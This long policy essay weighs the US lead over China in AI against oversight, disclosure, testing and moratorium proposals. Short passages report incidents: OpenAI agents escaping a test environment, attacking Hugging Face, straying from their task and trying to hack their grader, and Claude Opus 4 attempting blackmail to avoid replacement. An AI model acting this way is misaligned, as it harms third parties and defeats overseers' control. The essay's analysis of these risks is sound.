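# Keeping the US lead over China in AI while requiring oversight and transparency

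## What the lead, oversight and transparency mean

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and the American companies are ahead. Since at least 2023, American politicians, officials and executives have argued over whether the government can impose safety rules on these companies without giving up that advantage. Some proposed rules would only require a company to publish its safety procedures, while others would let a government agency block a new system. Two members of Congress want to outlaw systems too powerful for humans to control. Much of the argument depends on words that people use in different senses, especially "lead."

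### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, legislators tend to define the term by compute, the computing power (mainly from specialised chips) used to train and run a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a state law on AI transparency, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Running continuously, 100,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would reach that threshold in less than twelve days.

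Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Compute is only a rough measure of danger. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

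The main American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Their closest Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (GLM). According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models in late November 2026 with 65 points on an index that combines many tests, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

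Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and no authority can recall every copy, so a government that wants to stop an open-weight release has to act before publication.

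### Why compute matters

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Models improve fairly predictably as developers put more compute and data into training. Researchers also need compute for experiments to find better methods, so a chip shortage slows research as well as training. After training, every answer a model gives a customer also uses compute.

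American companies have far more computing power than Chinese companies. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the roughly $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. The US government protects this advantage with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

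Chinese models have nonetheless stayed fairly close. Anthropic attributes this to the talent of Chinese researchers, but also to smuggled chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. Anthropic competes with these developers and stands to gain if Washington cuts off their chips and their access to American models. Other companies have interests too. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, and developers who oppose mandatory testing would have to pay for it.

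### Several things called "the lead"

The Anthropic paper divides the competition into four fronts:

1. Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
2. Domestic adoption: which countries work AI most effectively into their businesses and public bodies.
3. Global distribution: whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
4. Resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic change that AI brings.

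Anthropic ranks intelligence first and says little about resilience. Others divide the competition differently. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, one of which is the use of AI by national security organisations. Anthropic's list omits compute because it contributes to every front, but people also speak of a compute lead. So "the lead" may refer to model capability, compute, domestic adoption or worldwide distribution.

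The US lead over China in AI usually means a lead in model capability. Analysts tend to measure it by how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and in late 2026 their estimates ranged from about three to nine months. Other measures of the lead, such as compute, don't necessarily change with it. Anthropic says the United States has a wide lead in compute and a much narrower one in models.

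Many observers think China leads in domestic adoption, but Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports the opposite case. According to the summary, American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek's model had no information systems to supply it with data. A country with the second-best models might still win on distribution by charging less. In one of Anthropic's two imagined versions of 2028, Chinese data centres spread through poorer markets because their models are cheap and good enough.

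Switching between meanings of "lead" can make an American lead look more fragile than it is. Qian makes this complaint in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay on the Chinese advantages that Americans cite against regulation. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some take this as a sign that it will win. But electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that Chinese developers lack, so Qian concludes that a temporary American slowdown would matter little. The argument is persuasive about electricity, but less so against someone who values adoption for its own sake and would consider China the winner if its models were weaker but used in every factory.

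It is also unclear how large a lead is enough. When Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown, "How far ahead is far ahead?", none had a clear answer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Anthropic concedes that even the word "race" is misleading, since there may be no finish line after which one side has won for good. If there isn't one, losing a few months would not be a final defeat, and waiting for a safe lead before regulating would mean waiting indefinitely.

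### The measures, from weakest to strongest

A transparency requirement obliges a developer to disclose something to the public or the government. Oversight means checks by someone outside the developer who has access to its models or records. A developer can meet a transparency requirement without submitting to oversight, and treating every proposal as equally strong "regulation" causes much confusion.

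The mildest measure is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish its safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, but doesn't set how safe a model has to be. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, an early version of Senate Bill 53 set no standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws. Whether Congress should override such laws with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption, is a separate dispute.

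Outside checking goes further. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines whether a developer does what its own safety rules or the law require. In pre-deployment testing, evaluators measure a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. Private organisations and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, both do some of this work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a more intrusive form, in which evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. He has committed Anthropic to this step. These evaluators can report what they find, but they cannot forbid a release.

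Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models with aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they may carry passengers. He would have qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. A rule that covers only releases would delay a developer less than one that also covers training and internal use, because the company could train its next model while it waits for permission. In November 2026 Amodei moved partway toward the broader rule. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) lists among the proposals a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

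The strongest measure is a moratorium, which halts some kind of development temporarily or permanently. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems that exceed human capabilities.

In practice, people adopt or support some of these measures without the others. Senate Bill 53 once included independent audits from 2030, but by September 2025 its sponsors had dropped them to address opponents' concerns, while the disclosure duties remained (California Assembly, 2025). Amodei supports disclosure, outside testing and the power to block a release, but calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

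The most common objection to a moratorium is that American developers would stand still while Chinese developers caught up and passed them. The objection is weaker for measures that cause less delay. A moratorium delays development for as long as it lasts, while blocking a release delays that release by perhaps weeks or months. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff hours but need not delay a training run, so the objection to a moratorium is not by itself a reason to oppose disclosure.

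Other objections do apply to the milder measures. Disclosure could give rivals useful information, which is why the California law lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that bears on national security. Rules written too early may also target the wrong dangers, a worry Amodei had about AI legislation in 2023 and 2024. Finally, opponents fear that mild rules will lead to stricter ones. They have some basis for this, since Amodei describes transparency laws as a way to gather evidence for stricter laws. But this prediction about politics needs its own evidence, because it does not follow from anything China might do during a moratorium.

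Public statements often leave the strength of the measure unclear. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that President Trump, at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, said that the United States opposes anything that would "control and stifle" AI. He also said that the country had to be very careful in managing AI's bad elements. A listener could take the first remark to rule out a government veto on new models, but it is unclear whether it rules out a duty to report accidents.

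### Three senses of "compatible"

The claim that a lead and oversight are compatible is similarly ambiguous. In 2023, the newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued that reporting duties would barely slow research, that the American lead was large enough for the US to adopt rules and stay ahead even if they stifled innovation, and that rules would help people adopt AI. Each argument supports a different kind of compatibility, so refuting one does not refute the others.

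In the strictest sense, keeping the lead while requiring oversight and transparency means that these requirements never conflict with the lead. This may well be true of particular duties. For example, publishing the results of tests a developer has already run doesn't slow any training run. But it is a very strong claim about oversight in general, because one rule that delayed one important model would refute it.

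In a looser sense, oversight and the lead do conflict, but the delay from oversight is small compared with the lead. For example, a government might hold up a release for one month when American models are six months ahead. This claim depends on measuring the delay and the lead for the same thing, and on how often the delay recurs. If every new generation of models has to wait two months before anyone may use it to build the next, three generations could use up a six-month lead, unless the developers did useful work during the wait or Chinese developers slowed down as well. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them.

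In the most ambitious sense, oversight and the lead advance each other. For example, a law requiring developers to protect their model weights from theft keeps dangerous systems from criminals and American technology from Chinese competitors. The newsletter gives an older example from 1974, when Congress limited how much cardholders could lose to credit card fraud. The payment networks could no longer pass those losses on, so they developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks to detect fraud. Public trust in the cards also grew. This shows that oversight can help an industry, though one well-chosen case cannot show how often it does.

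The lead might also help oversight. Anthropic argues that in a close race, developers feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate, so a comfortable lead makes caution easier. A person could accept this and still doubt that rules help the lead, so the two claims need separate proof.

### The three positions

President Trump and others who put speed first argue that the United States should not adopt rules that slow its developers while China keeps advancing. Others, including Amodei, think the country can require disclosure, outside testing and even government approval of new models and still stay ahead, especially if it keeps China from getting advanced chips. A third group, including Casar and Sanders, who would outlaw superintelligence, wants to slow or end the race and holds that some AI is too dangerous for any country to build.

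## The case for putting speed first

People who put speed first want the United States to burden its AI developers as little as possible while China is close behind. In most of their best-known statements, they object to a particular measure, such as an executive order, a set of state laws or a moratorium. They rarely call for no rules at all.

### What its advocates have said

Vice President JD Vance made this case at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he credited America's huge investments in AI to its open regulatory environment. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", as quoted in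 Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). His four main points, none of which dealt with disclosure, were that American AI should remain the world's standard, regulation should stay light, models should be free of ideological bias, and workers should benefit.

Two weeks earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with R1, a cheap and capable model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI "czar", took it as proof that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", Sacks wrote, answering "Obviously not", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. One of the order's many provisions had required developers of the largest models to give the government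 their safety-test results. Sacks was therefore welcoming the end of a reporting requirement, though he attacked the order as a whole and did not single out that provision.

By July 2026, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Sacks had narrowed his complaints to bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He also said America could address risks "in a targeted way", which leaves room for some rules and perhaps for disclosure.

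OpenAI and Google argued for putting speed first in their March 2025 submissions on the administration's AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a critique of the speed-first position, quotes both. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws could weaken the economy and national security. It offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and too little to the harm misguided regulation can do. Both companies supported a federal law to override state ones, according to Just Security's survey of the submissions. Such a law could also remove state disclosure requirements, leaving nothing in their place unless Congress added federal ones.

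OpenAI has not always taken this line. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for AI regulation many times before, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, and in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". "European-style regulations" could mean anything from a ban to a paperwork requirement. Altman, a witness at the hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which fits almost any view of what regulation is sensible.

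The argument returned in September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown. "Who wins AI wins," Trump told CBS News, but he also said, "We can put guardrails." On CNN the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium "because China will overlap us". TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* quotes both men. Two days later, again speaking about a moratorium, Johnson said that the country would "lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

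Johnson has also made a broader claim, reported in Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*, that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. He also thinks that AI companies "can self-regulate", which would leave disclosure up to them. This view implies that a law is unnecessary, but he did not say in these remarks that a duty to publish safety plans or report accidents would make the United States lose its lead.

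### The argument in five premises

These statements leave a good deal unsaid. Written out in full, the argument they share runs roughly as follows:

1. It matters greatly which country leads in AI.
2. The American lead is thin.
3. Rules slow developers down.
4. China will not accept equal rules.
5. The speed that the rules cost is worth more than the risk they remove.

The conclusion is that the United States should not adopt the rules. The first four premises show only that rules have a downside. Someone could accept all four and still support a given rule because it prevents something worse, so the argument depends heavily on the comparison in the last premise.

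**Who leads.** In an interview quoted by the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2025), Sacks said that no American should accept a world in which China could "reap the economic and military benefits" of better AI. Vance spoke of authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. Who leads also matters because a small lead may grow. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest.

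Automated research could make each month of lead more valuable. If China trails by six months and capability, on some scale, doubles every year, American models are about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If automated research cuts the doubling time to three months in both countries, the same six-month lag makes American models four times as capable.

Few people on any side dispute that the US lead over China is a matter of months. In January 2025 Sacks put it at three to six months, reasoning in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that R1 roughly matched an OpenAI model released about four months earlier. OpenAI told the government that the lead "is not wide and is narrowing", according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). Kimi K3 later took first place in a ranking of front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see),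 though one ranking is weak evidence about models in general.

**Whether rules slow developers.** One argument that they do is that regulators know too little. Developers learn what a new model can do before officials do, and a test that legislators write into law may be obsolete a year later, though developers must still run it. This is a good reason to avoid detailed technical standards, but it is a weak argument against disclosure rules, which would give officials information they lack.

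Another argument is that the fixed costs of compliance weigh more heavily on small companies. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Vance said that the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, leaves smaller firms with endless legal bills, and that some have blocked European users. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, fell hardest on small banks. But few small firms train frontier models, and California's law exempts small frontier developers from its heavier duties. The argument is therefore stronger against rules for everyone who builds with AI than against rules for frontier developers.

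Vance also suspects that large companies ask for safety rules to burden their smaller competitors, and Sacks has accused companies of seeking "regulatory capture". That suspicion is reasonable, but it is equally reasonable to suspect self-interest when large companies ask for relief from rules, as OpenAI and Google did. Sacks also has a financial interest as an investor in AI.

"If we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states", Sacks said in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), "we could lose the AI race". Two states might require reports of the same accident in different forms and by different deadlines. Developers can hardly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's rules may in effect apply nationwide. These are real problems, but a single national rule would solve them whether it was weak or strict.

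Opponents of regulation also expect light rules to become stricter. An agency that receives accident reports has staff, a budget and a list of accidents to cite when it asks for more power. Less than a year after California passed its transparency law, Anthropic proposed letting the federal government block AI releases, and Axios suggested that Sacks's post about Kimi K3 could be a response to that proposal. But rules can also become less strict before they pass, as California's did when its sponsors dropped independent audits.

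**Whether China would accept equal rules.** In response to Sacks's "Obviously not," Fortune (2025) said that China had adopted AI rules of its own. But the speed-first argument does not depend on China having no AI rules. China could regulate its chatbots strictly and still refuse to slow its most advanced research when the United States did. An American rule would then delay only the United States.

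The best support for the premise that speed is worth more than safety is that American rules cannot stop Chinese developers from releasing dangerous models. Suppose an American agency blocks a model because it would help criminals break into computer systems, and five months later a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable one. The agency has delayed the danger by five months. Software companies could use that time to fix flaws, but the delay is worth much less than preventing the danger altogether.

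The case for putting speed first is weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own work. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. A rule that prevented such an accident at an American company would reduce the risk regardless of what anyone in China did.

### Abiri's three assumptions

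Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the speed-first position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". As he describes it, its supporters think that oversight could never reduce risk enough to make up for the harm to national security from losing even one month. Few of the people quoted above would go that far. Vance does not dismiss all safety concerns, Sacks accepts targeted measures, and Johnson speaks of balancing the race against the need to make models safe. Their more modest claim, that the burdens of particular rules outweigh the benefits, is harder to refute. It is also less useful to them, because they cannot use it to reject a new proposal until someone has estimated that proposal's burdens and benefits.

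Abiri argues that the position rests on three assumptions, all of which have to be true:

1. A burst of speed produces a durable lead, which rivals cannot quickly close.
2. Rules slow innovation enough to matter in the race.
3. Getting there first brings a net security benefit, even after counting the dangers of building fast with few safeguards.

He thinks all three are false. His evidence against a durable lead is a ranking in which people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. He attributes the narrowing to cheaper training methods, openly published research and weights, and researchers who change jobs. Developers had given away many of the models that spread so quickly, so the evidence is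 a weaker guide to how fast a closely guarded model would spread.

Abiri disputes the claim that rules slow innovation, mostly with evidence from other industries, including finance, cars and medicine. For example, the American drug regulator now reviews new medicines far faster than it did before Congress reformed the process in 1992. This shows that a well-run review can speed up, but the median review still takes about ten months. On current estimates, a wait that long would use up the whole American lead in AI. Drug companies could accept that delay because no foreign rival was about to overtake them. His evidence gives stronger support to the claim that some rules do little to slow innovation than to the claim that a licence for frontier models would do little to slow it.

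On security, he argues that fast and lightly governed development would first make cyberattacks and misinformation easier, then biological weapons, and might finally produce systems that nobody can control. Rivals could also steal or copy the winner's systems and remove their safeguards, in which case the winner would have supplied everyone else with advanced AI.

### What extra speed buys

Advocates of speed point out how quickly China has narrowed the US lead. In the most important part of this critique, Abiri asks what the United States gains by going a little faster if China can catch up that quickly.

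How much a delay shrinks the American lead depends on how China catches up. Suppose American models are six months ahead and a rule delays American developers by one month. If Chinese developers advance at their own pace, using their own research and chips, the lead falls to five months. If they advance only by copying American models, the rule delays them by a month too, because they cannot copy a model until it exists, and the lead stays at six months. In that case, abolishing the rule would bring each new model to both countries a month earlier but would not lengthen the lead.

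Actual Chinese progress is some mixture of the two. The more of it that comes from distillation and stolen secrets, the less of its lead the US loses by delaying, so attributing China's progress to copying weakens the claim that every month counts. Advocates of speed can reply that the government should stop the copying, and Vance promised in Paris to protect American AI and chips from theft. If that worked, speed would matter more, but it might require a law making developers guard their weights, which would itself be a form of regulation.

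Rapid spread is a problem for Abiri's position too. If dangerous abilities reach other countries within months, rules in one country provide only months of safety, as in the example of the blocked model. Abiri accepts that countries acting alone are unlikely to manage these risks, and he calls for international cooperation. So for risks that cross borders, his proposal depends on China's willingness to accept limits, which Sacks doubts.

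### Whether a few months could be decisive

Abiri concedes that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure, set the dominant technical standards or make breakthroughs in defence. Advocates of speed can build on this, because even a temporary lead can be used to achieve something lasting. If one country had the first model that could find software flaws far better than any human expert, it could repair its own systems, and break into other countries', before anyone else had a similar model. Its rivals would get one eventually, but they could not recover the secrets they had lost in the meantime.

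Automated research could make this more likely. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so rivals could not distil a company's best system if only its own researchers could use it. Copying would become harder just as the lead began to compound, although rivals could still steal the weights or hire the people who built the system.

Abiri responds to the compounding argument by claiming that early rules on nuclear and chemical weapons and on biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. The comparison is weak because a chemical weapon does not help its owner design the next one, and the compounding argument depends on AI's ability to do this. His better argument is that nobody may be able to recall or repair a very advanced system that has escaped control. If AI is improving so fast that one month could decide the race, developers also have very little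 time to notice a mistake before they build the next system on top of it, so a month of checking would be valuable too.

Even if a few months could be decisive, there may still be time for some rules. Suppose the leading country needs three months alone with some new ability to gain a lasting advantage, and it is six months ahead. Rules could then delay it by up to three months without losing that advantage. The argument for speed therefore supports a limit on the total delay. Advocates of speed may object that nobody knows how many months the leader would need, so each month lost reduces its chances. They are right about the uncertainty, but nobody knows how likely a disaster is either, and each safety check a developer skips may make one more likely.

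## The case that a lead and oversight are compatible

Many people who want rules for AI developers agree with Vance and Sacks that it matters which country leads. They disagree about the price. In their view the United States can afford the rules, and some of them think the rules would make its lead easier to keep. Their argument has four premises, which support different claims about compatibility:

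| Premise | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Modest measures are cheap. | Any delay is small compared with the lead. |
| The lead rests mainly on chips, talent and capital, which disclosure doesn't touch. | Disclosure and the lead don't conflict at all. |
| A lead gives developers time to make their systems safe. | The lead helps oversight. |
| Safe and secure systems help a country stay ahead. | Oversight helps the lead. |

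The first two premises apply only to modest measures. Some of the best-known supporters of this position now ask for much stronger ones, which they can defend only if the US lead is longer than the delay those measures would cause.

### Cheap rules and scarce chips

Claudia Wilson, then an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, made an early version of the argument in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024). She proposed that Congress require safety tests for the most powerful models. A developer could release such a model only if it passed or the developer had reduced the danger. Wilson estimated that the tests would cost well under 1% as much as training a model, and concluded that "there is no tradeoff" between AI safety and American primacy.

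Her estimate doesn't establish compatibility in this strictest sense, because it covers the cost in money but not the delay. A developer whose model fails must make it safer before release, which could take months however little the tests cost. For the armed forces, Wilson answers that security agencies can get access to a model before the public does, so a late public release need not delay them. That answer would not work for a rule that limited training, since the agencies cannot use a model that nobody has trained.

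Anthropic's experience gives some support to milder testing. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), a statement to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the company's co-founder described a testing agreement it had made with the government in August 2024. Since then, Anthropic had released some of the world's most capable models after the government tested them. But the agreement was voluntary, and Anthropic kept the right to release whatever it chose.

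The case is simpler for disclosure, because a law that makes a developer publish its safety plan takes away none of its chips, engineers or investors. Chips matter most to the US lead because they are what Chinese developers lack most. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic cites a projection that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Talent is a less secure advantage, since Anthropic describes Chinese researchers as world-class.

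Disclosure might still give away secrets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that published a report on automated AI research in August 2026, thinks this risk is manageable. Chinese companies probably know most of the general technical facts already, and developers could keep new breakthroughs to themselves or share them only with the government. IFP wants the law to require developers to disclose how they manage risks, what incidents occur and what rules they train their models to follow, but to let them choose whether to publish technical measurements.

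A disclosure law can also be cheap for companies to follow because it requires little. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the California law and keeps another "for real". If he is right, outsiders learn less from the published framework than they might think. Supporters therefore have to show that a measure is useful as well as cheap, and some changes that would make it more useful would also make it more expensive.

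Two arguments support the premise that safe systems help the US keep its lead. Wilson's is about adoption. Only 39% of Americans said at the time that they would trust AI at work, and she expected testing to raise that trust, as it does for aeroplanes and food. This is plausible, but a survey about trust doesn't show how many businesses would buy more AI if a law required tests. The argument about security is stronger. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal model weights, and that a rival who stole a model able to do AI research could use it to train its own models. Better protection would slow such a rival directly.

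### Time to make systems safe

Clark told the committee that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", because developers also had to make AI safe. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at an invented company. The model had access to emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail the executive. Anthropic had deliberately made the situation extreme, and Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests. He concluded that America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China.

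This explains why someone worried about safety might want American companies to win. It doesn't show that those companies can manage the risk, and the attack by OpenAI's models a year later is evidence that they sometimes can't. The gap in safeguards is also smaller than Clark's conclusion suggests. On 24 questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning, DeepSeek's updated R1 refused to answer 4, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. The Claude models did much better but still answered about half. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the test.

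In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic puts more weight on the size of the lead. It thinks the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes the gaps in its chip controls and curbs distillation. A lead that large would ease the pressure on companies to skip safety tests, and Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States is far ahead.

In the paper, Anthropic asks the government to tighten chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI, but none of these requests is a safety rule for American developers. A two-year lead would give developers time for safety work, but they could as easily use that time to sell more products or build the next model sooner. The argument that a lead gives time for safety therefore depends on companies having a rule, or some other reason, to use the time that way.

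### Pairing transparency with chip controls

IFP tries to supply both. Its report responds to a letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP is unsure how much automated research will speed AI up or how dangerous it will be. It therefore looks for measures that officials would have little reason to regret if the danger proved small, and sets five criteria for them. A measure should:

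1. target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

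A duty to report accidents does well on this list because it costs little and officials would learn from the reports even if AI never automated its own research. A ban on training larger models would do badly, because it would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small, and a country that adopted it alone would fall behind less cautious ones.

IFP's 23 recommendations include a federal transparency law and tighter chip controls. IFP estimates that the United States can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about ten times as much available to use. Chinese companies narrow the gap by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and buying some American chips legally, and they may also order chips from foreign factories through front companies. IFP estimates that the tenfold advantage gives the United States a lead of about eight months.

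Closing these routes, along with stricter limits on chipmaking equipment, could raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold and add "several months" to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more months. American companies could then move computing power from automated research to safety work and stay ahead.

IFP puts the best case at more than two years. Eight months plus seven months is fifteen, so the chip measures would have to add at least nine more, which is a generous reading of "several". The distillation figure is an estimate from American industry, which wants protection from distillation.

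Chipmakers have reason to oppose chip controls, and AI developers have reason to oppose oversight and transparency requirements, so Congress could pass either policy without the other. Chip controls alone would lengthen the US lead without requiring anyone to use it for safety.

### How Anthropic's demands grew

Anthropic has consistently supported chip controls. After DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the releases made such controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as quoted by the newsletter ChinaTalk. The company's demands for rules in the US have grown much more than its demands for chip controls.

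In 2025 Anthropic asked for transparency. Amodei explained in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that detailed rules had seemed premature, partly because Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy showed that requirements that hardly matter can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. He expected disclosure to provide the evidence for better rules.

By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding tests like those in aviation, with the government able to block releases. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown two months earlier how serious a threat AI could be to computer security. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes and need stricter rules, but he didn't want to propose those rules before the evidence supported them.

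Three months later, Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for the change. First, he writes, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

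Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because developers could not have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

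His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation.

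*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a critical commentary in The New Indian Express, lists the four levels of agreement Amodei describes for the proposed talks with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares with SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. The commentary objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

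In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The outline includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and limits on how fast the frontier advances. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability for carelessness.

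Amodei still rejects stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. America would keep its lead if China joined the pause, so Amodei would have to base his objection on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

### Using the lead without losing it

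The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than most estimates of the current lead. Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous level of capability in January 2028, and Chinese developers eight months later. If the Americans take an extra year and the Chinese keep to their schedule, the Chinese get there four months before the Americans. With a two-year lead, the Americans could take the extra year and still arrive a year ahead. Amodei's slowdown therefore depends on a longer lead or slower Chinese progress, but a disclosure law doesn't require either.

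Chinese developers might slow down if American ones did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them with cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The developers copy American models, buy training data after it becomes cheaper, and use methods American companies have already proved. The article estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

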